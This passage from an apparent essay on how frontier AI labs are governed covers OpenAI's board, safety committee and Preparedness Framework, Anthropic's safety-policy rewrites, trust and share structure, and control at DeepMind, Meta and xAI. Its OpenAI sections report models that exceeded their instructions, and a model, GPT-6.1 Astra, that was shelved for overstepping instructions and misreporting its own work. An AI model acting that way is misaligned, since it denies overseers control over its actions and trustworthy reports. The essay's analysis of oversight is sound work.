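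This gave the directors a much milder tool than dismissing the chief executive, one they could use without risking a mass resignation. It is unknown how often they use it. The Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 gives the launch decision to the chief executive or a delegate, and lets the board reverse it. The two accounts are compatible if "final say" means a veto, but a veto that the committee must initiate is weaker than a rule requiring its approval before every release. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be" reviewed with the staff advisory group and overseen by the committee, which does not sound like required approval.

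In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI under human control and worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

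Managers who wanted someone to approve whatever they decided would hardly have picked Kolter. But by Sizov's account, he had made no public comment on that summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee objects in private or never objects.

### What two attorneys general obtained

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and drop the caps on returns, because investors were offering more money on condition that it did so. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have fought the plan in court. They used that position to bargain. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object, on terms that included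 these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation. It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
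- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must give the attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, obtained similar terms in a written agreement with the company.

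The second term goes well beyond the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. On paper, if OpenAI's directors think a release is too dangerous for the public, they may not approve it for the sake of profit. This is also the closest OpenAI has come to what Berle demanded of Dodd in 1932, a duty to someone other than shareholders with a named official to enforce it. If the company broke the terms, the attorneys general could ask a court to enforce them, but users, employees and the wider public got no right to sue.

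The terms have two weaknesses. First, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director can sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model soon, so a court would struggle to call even a risky launch disloyal. Second, the attorneys general can't act on a problem until they find out about it, and they have many other things to do. Their leverage was greatest before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed their consent.

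When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Christiano was appointed about a month before the deadline for a second foundation director from outside the company's board, and would meet that requirement if he stays off it. Even so, most of the foundation directors, who can remove the company's directors, are company directors themselves.

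### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the board crisis. The framework created the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, and limited the development and release of models according to their risk level, as summarised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. The April 2025 version covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

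Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests on a new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold and may order deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends launching, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides which course to take.

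A High model must have adequate safeguards before release. Under the framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The first real test of this rule came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It had already stopped part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold. But OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation of Astra continued under stricter security.

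Whether that broke the rule depends on how strictly it is read. On a strict reading, a company that suspects Critical capabilities should stop everything until it has written the new standard. On a looser one, the rule applies only once the company is sure, and the August security requirements were the new standard. Both readings are defensible, and only OpenAI was entitled to choose between them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had placed a model at that level, and OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards within days.

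Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, on certain conditions, after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This gives managers similar discretion. The reasoning behind the clause is sound up to a point. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI protects few people by withholding its own.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it. Suppose a careless developer's release creates a 2% yearly chance of a disaster. A second company relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.1 percentage points, which it calls negligible, and a third then does the same starting from 2.1%. Each stays slightly more careful than the least careful company, so that company sets the standard for all of them.

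A less noticed passage has the same effect without the conditions. When the advisory group judges whether any model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI must announce that it is using the clause on rivals, but the framework requires no announcement when the risk from a rival's model makes OpenAI's own look less dangerous by comparison.

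All these rules are in a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires. So a regulator who wanted to hold OpenAI to its published plan would probably have to start with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for regulators. According to OpenAI, its legal department oversees changes to that framework, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight".

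### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence for leaving safety decisions to managers is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its instructions and sometimes misreported its own work. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October.

No statute would have produced this decision. The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. OpenAI's legal framework does have risk levels for loss of control, but they describe how capable, autonomous and deceptive a model is, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A legislator writing in 2025 could hardly have specified how often a model may exceed its authority before it becomes unfit to sell. Jain's department had the test results, understood them and acted within weeks, before the finished product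 could hurt anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's managers made this decision under scrutiny, though. A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some had exceeded their instructions, and according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. Launching a model known to be more deceptive would therefore have been bad for business as well as bad safety practice. OpenAI also still had the earlier Astra to sell. The decision shows that managers can use their discretion well when they are being watched, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do with less attention on them and a rival ahead.

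Outsiders learned very little about the decision even after it was public. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations, and the reports do not give the size of the decline. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish test results for major deployments, but not for models it never deploys. Outsiders therefore cannot compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the models OpenAI did release to see whether OpenAI held them to the same standard.

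If Altman had seen the same results and launched anyway, the Safety and Security Committee could have stopped him, provided somebody had told it in time. The attorneys general could have complained that the company's directors were putting profit before the mission, but they would first have needed the results. A shareholder would have had no case, since the directors could show they had considered the risk. A worried employee could have reported a breach of the framework to OpenAI itself, or gone to a newspaper.

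In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports on its models' misbehaviour, starting with six cases, the earliest from October 2025. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after others had reported them, and that OpenAI said the six were neither a complete list nor representative of the most severe cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Kai Chen, OpenAI's new head of alignment research, as saying that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

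The government had more influence than the statutes gave it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of another model, GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. According to Yeniçağ, OpenAI released the model after getting official approval. A White House request is hard for a company to refuse, but it has no published standard, and the next administration, or this one at another time, may not make it.

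Managers also used their discretion to release a more dangerous product. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated Critical that finds and exploits security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. A flat legal ban on releasing Critical models would have kept this tool from defenders. But the model also helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, and if OpenAI vets one customer badly, people who had no part in the choice could have their computers attacked.

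OpenAI no longer argues that each company should decide alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that Altman and Brockman have called for shared safety standards, so that companies which take more precautions do not fall behind. OpenAI cited its own training pause, which it said had hurt it competitively and which it had to decide on without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal did not specify who would enforce the shared standards.

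### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described in 2017 how a company with good intentions can lose them, a process they called amoral drift. Suppose a clean company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A shareholder who owns one of a billion shares may dislike pollution, but her sale will almost certainly not decide the outcome. She gains $10 and does not feel responsible, so she sells, and so do the others. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and start polluting before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales's remedies, such as special voting shares or a board like a charitable foundation's, all take power from shareholders.

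OpenAI had already done that. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, in a Harvard Business Review article in December 2023, two weeks after Altman's return. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* develops the idea and calls the staff and big suppliers who can still push such a company towards profit "superstakeholders".

Much of OpenAI's record fits the argument for outside obligation. In 2023, pressure from staff and Microsoft, who had no vote on the matter, reversed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. The Superalignment team lost out to products in competing for computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that October it removed the caps on investors' returns.

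Other parts of this history fit the theory badly. Drift should run in one direction, but the safety committee became more independent between 2024 and 2026, and the attorneys general wrote a stricter duty into the restructuring than OpenAI's directors had chosen for themselves. In 2026 OpenAI stopped training runs, accepted high monitoring costs and shelved a model. Defenders of the theory can answer that caution was profitable after a public scandal, and they may be right, but a theory that attributes both launches and delays to profit is hard to disprove. The decisive evidence against it would be a costly act of caution that outsiders were unlikely to notice, and outsiders rarely hear of such acts.

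The theory also only partly explains November 2023. Employees with valuable shares had a motive to bring Altman back, but so did employees who trusted him more than the four directors, who would not explain why they had fired him. Superstakeholders have the most power against a board that does not explain its decisions.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports research on foundation-owned companies, mostly European, which finds that they do fairly well financially. It also finds that some separation between the foundation's directors and the business's managers helps to stop the profit motive from taking over. The boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its business have had nearly the same members. If OpenAI drifts toward profit again once public attention moves on, this overlap is a likelier cause than any gap in the wording of the October 2025 terms.

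### The state suits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), in the magazine Tech Policy Press, the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

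These injuries are largely outside the Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked risks, leaving it to other company policies. A chatbot that deepens one user's delusions falls far below the threshold, no matter how many users this happens to. OpenAI could therefore have followed the framework fully and still have done everything the states allege.

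The states also don't have to rely on the October 2025 terms, because the duty they invoke is one that companies owe to the public, not to mislead people about their products. A state that proves such a claim can usually obtain civil penalties and a court order to change the product or the advertising. The states can use OpenAI's public assurances that ChatGPT is safe as evidence by comparing them with what its staff knew.

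The suits come after people have been hurt, and the states still have to prove their case. But if the suits survive early motions to dismiss, the states can demand internal test results and messages between safety staff and executives, and question those executives under oath about why they launched. None of OpenAI's other outside overseers has publicly used such powers.

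## Anthropic's safety policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up a business that sells shares and is not controlled by a charity. They then added two restraints of their own design. The Responsible Scaling Policy is a written plan for handling dangerous models, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect most of its directors. Anthropic had announced both by the autumn of 2023, weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

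### A promise to pause

The original policy of September 2023 sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models required higher levels. Anthropic wrote at the time that this implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

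Later versions specified that staff would test whether a new model had reached a capability threshold, such as giving serious help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological weapon. A model past the threshold needed matching safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

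Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the commitment. The company owed it to no one in particular, its own staff judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and its board could change the text. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the changes:

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Safety levels, with an implied duty to pause |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Separate capability thresholds and required safeguards; full assessments every six months instead of three |
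| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Third safety level no longer has to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite, without the commitment to pause alone |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; more say for the trust over outside reviews |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

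Some of these changes came after Anthropic had trouble keeping its own rules. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations because rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic volunteered this information and may well be right, but it had itself found the lapses, judged their seriousness and rewritten the rule. In May 2025 it narrowed the requirement on insiders eight days before it first applied the third safety level to a model, Claude Opus 4.

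### Why Anthropic dropped it

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, call version 3.0 the most significant update so far to Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do, and says it cannot commit to the second, more ambitious set of measures alone. It argues that the danger to the public comes from all developers together, and that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

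Suppose a careful company and a careless one each serve half the market. The careful company's models create a 1% yearly chance of disaster and the careless company's create a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful company stops and its customers move to the careless one, the total rises to about 6%. The total rises only if the customers move and the danger grows with use. If the danger comes from building a much more powerful model, and the careful company is about to build it, a pause removes that danger for as long as the company's lead lasts.

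Anthropic accepts that point, and an appendix sets out when it would still delay. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
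| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no commitment for the case in which several companies are roughly level and at least one is careless. That fairly describes the industry in 2026, so the conditions for a delay are unlikely to arise.

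Anthropic's plans for itself also become less definite as the danger grows. It expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends controls strong enough to stop even a developer's chief executive from misusing them, but writes that, acting alone, it cannot guarantee the safety of such models.

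The timing of the rewrite invites suspicion because the old policy was about to become burdensome. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that policy's threshold for automating research, but had admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. However, the person who led the rewrite had been arguing for it for about a year.

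That person defended the change in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not go back on its commitments. The post also points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A LessWrong commenter replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy that way in conversation, and that the company could have written a conditional commitment if it had meant to make one. Both accounts can be true, since a warning in the policy's text does little to correct the impression left by its headline promise. People who had joined Anthropic or opposed regulating it because of that promise had no remedy.

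Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still gave it credit for withdrawing the promise openly, which he thought more honest than quietly breaking it later. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is true of any company.

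### Who decides under the current policy

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Specialists draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on the risk assessment and on any development or release that depends on it. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards.

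When Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rivals' models make its own contribution to the danger look small, the procedure is stricter, and both the board and the trust must approve the report. OpenAI's framework lets its managers use the same reasoning without anyone else's prior approval, so Anthropic's rule is a real improvement on it.

Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out facts that matter for judging the risk. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete text and publish their criticisms. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review itself, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Its approval guards against an arrangement like the one at McKesson & Robbins, whose president could hire the company's auditors without involving the directors.

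Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible. Like OpenAI, Anthropic covers its legal obligations in separate documents.

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board could therefore approve a change that removes the trust's right to approve some Risk Reports, but the trust's power over the board is harder to take away.

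### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, whereas Berle and Means never explained in 1932 who would choose their neutral managers.

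The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. A trustee alarmed by a planned release would have to persuade the other trustees to replace some directors, and the new directors would then have to overrule Amodei. Few disputes over a release would last long enough for both steps to happen.

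The trustees have also been slow to use the power they have. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, sets out the board as it stood in early October:

- The trust elected four of the seven directors. Three were in place: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.
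- The common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.
- The preferred shareholders, who are mostly outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

The board thus had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months the trust did not have the board majority it was entitled to, because the trustees had not filled one of its seats.

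The law gives outsiders little power over the trustees. Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a page on Fried and Reiter's research, identifies the trust as a noncharitable purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no named beneficiaries. State attorneys general supervise charities such as OpenAI's foundation, but generally not trusts of this kind. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees neglected safety, the only people able to sue them would therefore probably have profited from the neglect.

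Stockholders also had a way to get rid of the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the trust's terms. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. And a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" for investors. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful, but Anthropic did not disclose its size. Three years later the trust agreement was still secret. Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops presumed that the agreement still contained such a clause.

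### One share with 50.1% of the votes

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that the Securities Act of 1933 requires, the trust keeps its board majority and the founders get most of the remaining power. Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders, will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The public's Class A shares will together have at most 49.9%, however many Anthropic sells.

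The founders can keep this control while owning very little of the company. They held about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at the end of September, according to figures from the amended prospectus in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of Anthropic but still 50.1% of the votes.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can decide. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the way the Class A shareholders have split, so the public's votes are decisive only when the founders disagree.

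Founder control ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This slows a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would become the strongest power in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz expects all this to happen well after the point at which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world.

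Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E shares carry votes on a few special matters, and employees will receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, insiders can override the trust in 2026, whereas investors could in 2023. Insiders who have promised away most of their wealth have less reason than Amazon or Google to want the trust removed for profit. But several of the founders also run the company, and the trust exists to choose the people who supervise them.

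Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules do not require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, a version of what Fan and Nguyen want the law to require of AI startups. Its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, do not come from AI research.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and profit

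The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the shares' value. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company may delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose. Anthropic also says the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, in which case people outside the company would bear most of the cost.

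These warnings protect Anthropic's managers. A shareholder would find it harder to complain that the company had sacrificed profit to safety, because it had warned him before he bought that it might. He would have a better case under the 1933 Act if the registration statement's description of Anthropic's safeguards proved materially false and the shares fell. People injured by an Anthropic model could not sue under that law.

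If Anthropic listed its shares, the stake that shareholders need to sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit would also fall from about $19 billion, at the company's May 2026 valuation, to $2 million.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. That matches version 3.0 of the safety policy. Lawyers write a prospectus to prevent lawsuits, so it shows little about a company's ideals, though it is a fairly good guide to what the company will not promise.

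### Ben & Jerry's risk

Anthropic's structure is designed mainly to protect its mission from pressure for profit, the amoral drift that people feared at OpenAI. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue instead that guardians who answer to nobody may overreach and hurt both the investors and the mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026).

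When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The independent directors chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. For about twenty years they and Unilever mostly kept their disputes private. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision cost investors money, as Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. More than 30 American states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and several sold their Unilever holdings, including New York, whose pension fund for state and local employees had $111 million invested. In 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee permanent rights to the business in Israel, the opposite of what the directors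 wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors who dismissed Altman endangered the company's finances, most of them then lost their seats, and several safety researchers later left. Fried and Reiter think regulators should not count on many companies to appoint such guardians voluntarily, at least without a way for investors to remove them, which they call a kill switch. Anthropic's stockholders' failsafe was one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians whom investors can dismiss will be less effective at protecting safety.

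Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Unilever also warned investors that week that rising costs would squeeze its margins, so Ben & Jerry's was probably not the whole reason for the fall. The feared losses at OpenAI never came, and the company was worth several times as much two years later. The board of Ben & Jerry's failed partly because it had too little power. It could make an announcement in the brand's name, but Unilever owned the business and could sell the Israeli rights without the board's consent.

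A loss to investors also does not by itself show that guardians have failed. If Anthropic's directors held back a model that would have earned $5 billion and killed a thousand people, the investors would be $5 billion poorer and the directors would have done their job. Fried and Reiter's more serious point is that guardians may harm the mission, because those who act rarely, in secret and without allies are likely to act badly, and no one can correct them beforehand. They usefully compare Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which self-appointed guardians control without such crises. Those guardians' purpose is to make money for their beneficiaries, so they seldom have to oppose the investors.

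The evidence so far at Anthropic supports the fear of drift better than the fear of overreach. The trustees left a board seat empty for months, they chose mostly experienced business people as directors, and no public record shows them blocking anything. The board had to consult them before it dropped the commitment to pause. The founders' 50.1% share of the general vote also makes a coup like the one at OpenAI less likely, because dissenting directors would have to contend with them. That share also weakens the reassurance that Fried and Reiter offered investors. They wrote before the filing, and if Mowshowitz is right, outside investors no longer hold the switch.

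### The Pentagon's answer to Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's managers have kept some limits that put the company at a disadvantage. In April 2026 they restricted a new model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it could find security flaws. They also refused to let the American military use Claude, the company's AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which brought them into conflict with the government.

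Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances on both points, but the Pentagon would not accept any restrictions. The administration then moved to cut the company's government business, according to the filing, as reported in Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). The Pentagon twice declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under different laws. The label is for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. On 27 August 2026, a date given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

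The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This argument has considerable merit. A rifle's maker cannot stop it from firing after the sale, but an AI developer can retrain a model, change its instructions or withdraw it. A commander who has built a system around Claude needs to know that it will work in a war that Anthropic's managers disapprove of. Elected officials also have a better claim than a company's founders to decide how a country defends itself, because voters can remove a president, while even Anthropic's own shareholders will not be able to remove its founders from control.

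But every AI developer can influence its models, so the argument would apply equally to any rival the Pentagon chose instead. Anthropic differed in having stated its limits openly, and a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. Calling the supplier a security risk goes much further, because it threatens the supplier's other business and discourages competitors from setting their own limits.

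Anthropic was in a weak position because its limits were voluntary, so it could cite only its own judgment against the government's. If Congress had prohibited fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could not lawfully have demanded them, and no supplier would have gained an advantage by agreeing to provide them. The dispute also complicates the view that outside power makes developers safer, because the government was pushing Anthropic to do more than its managers thought safe.

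The refusal is some of the better evidence against the theory of amoral drift, because it put government contracts at risk shortly before the company tried to sell shares. But it was also very public and may have won Anthropic customers and recruits who admired it. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

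## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, where ordinary company control applies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have nothing like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. Their managers answer to a parent company or a founder, so whoever controls the votes has final authority over whether to release a dangerous model.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent company, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's founders already expected AI to become extremely powerful, and as part of the sale they got Google to promise an ethics board. Google never disclosed who sat on it.

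DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, such as the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company and could replace its directors. DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent had written off £1.1 billion of its debts. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, created its business and controlled it from the start. Independence might not have made DeepMind much safer, though. It would still have needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year from a backer, and Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return shows how much influence a backer can have.

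In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models for Google's products. The head of the laboratory can delay a model, but Google's chief executive can overrule the delay. Both answer to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

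### Founders who control the votes

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive. He owns roughly an eighth of the company, but his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60% of the votes. He can replace any director who tries to stop a release.

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, state law required an outsider to assess the company's effect on society every year and xAI to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI gave up this status in May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. The change ended the yearly report, but it probably took away little that the public could have enforced, since the people a benefit corporation is meant to help generally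 cannot sue it.

In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, as Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported. SpaceX listed its shares in June. Investors who buy them have very little power over Musk:

- He controls a block of 85.1% of the votes, with no end date, according to the National Law Review (2026).
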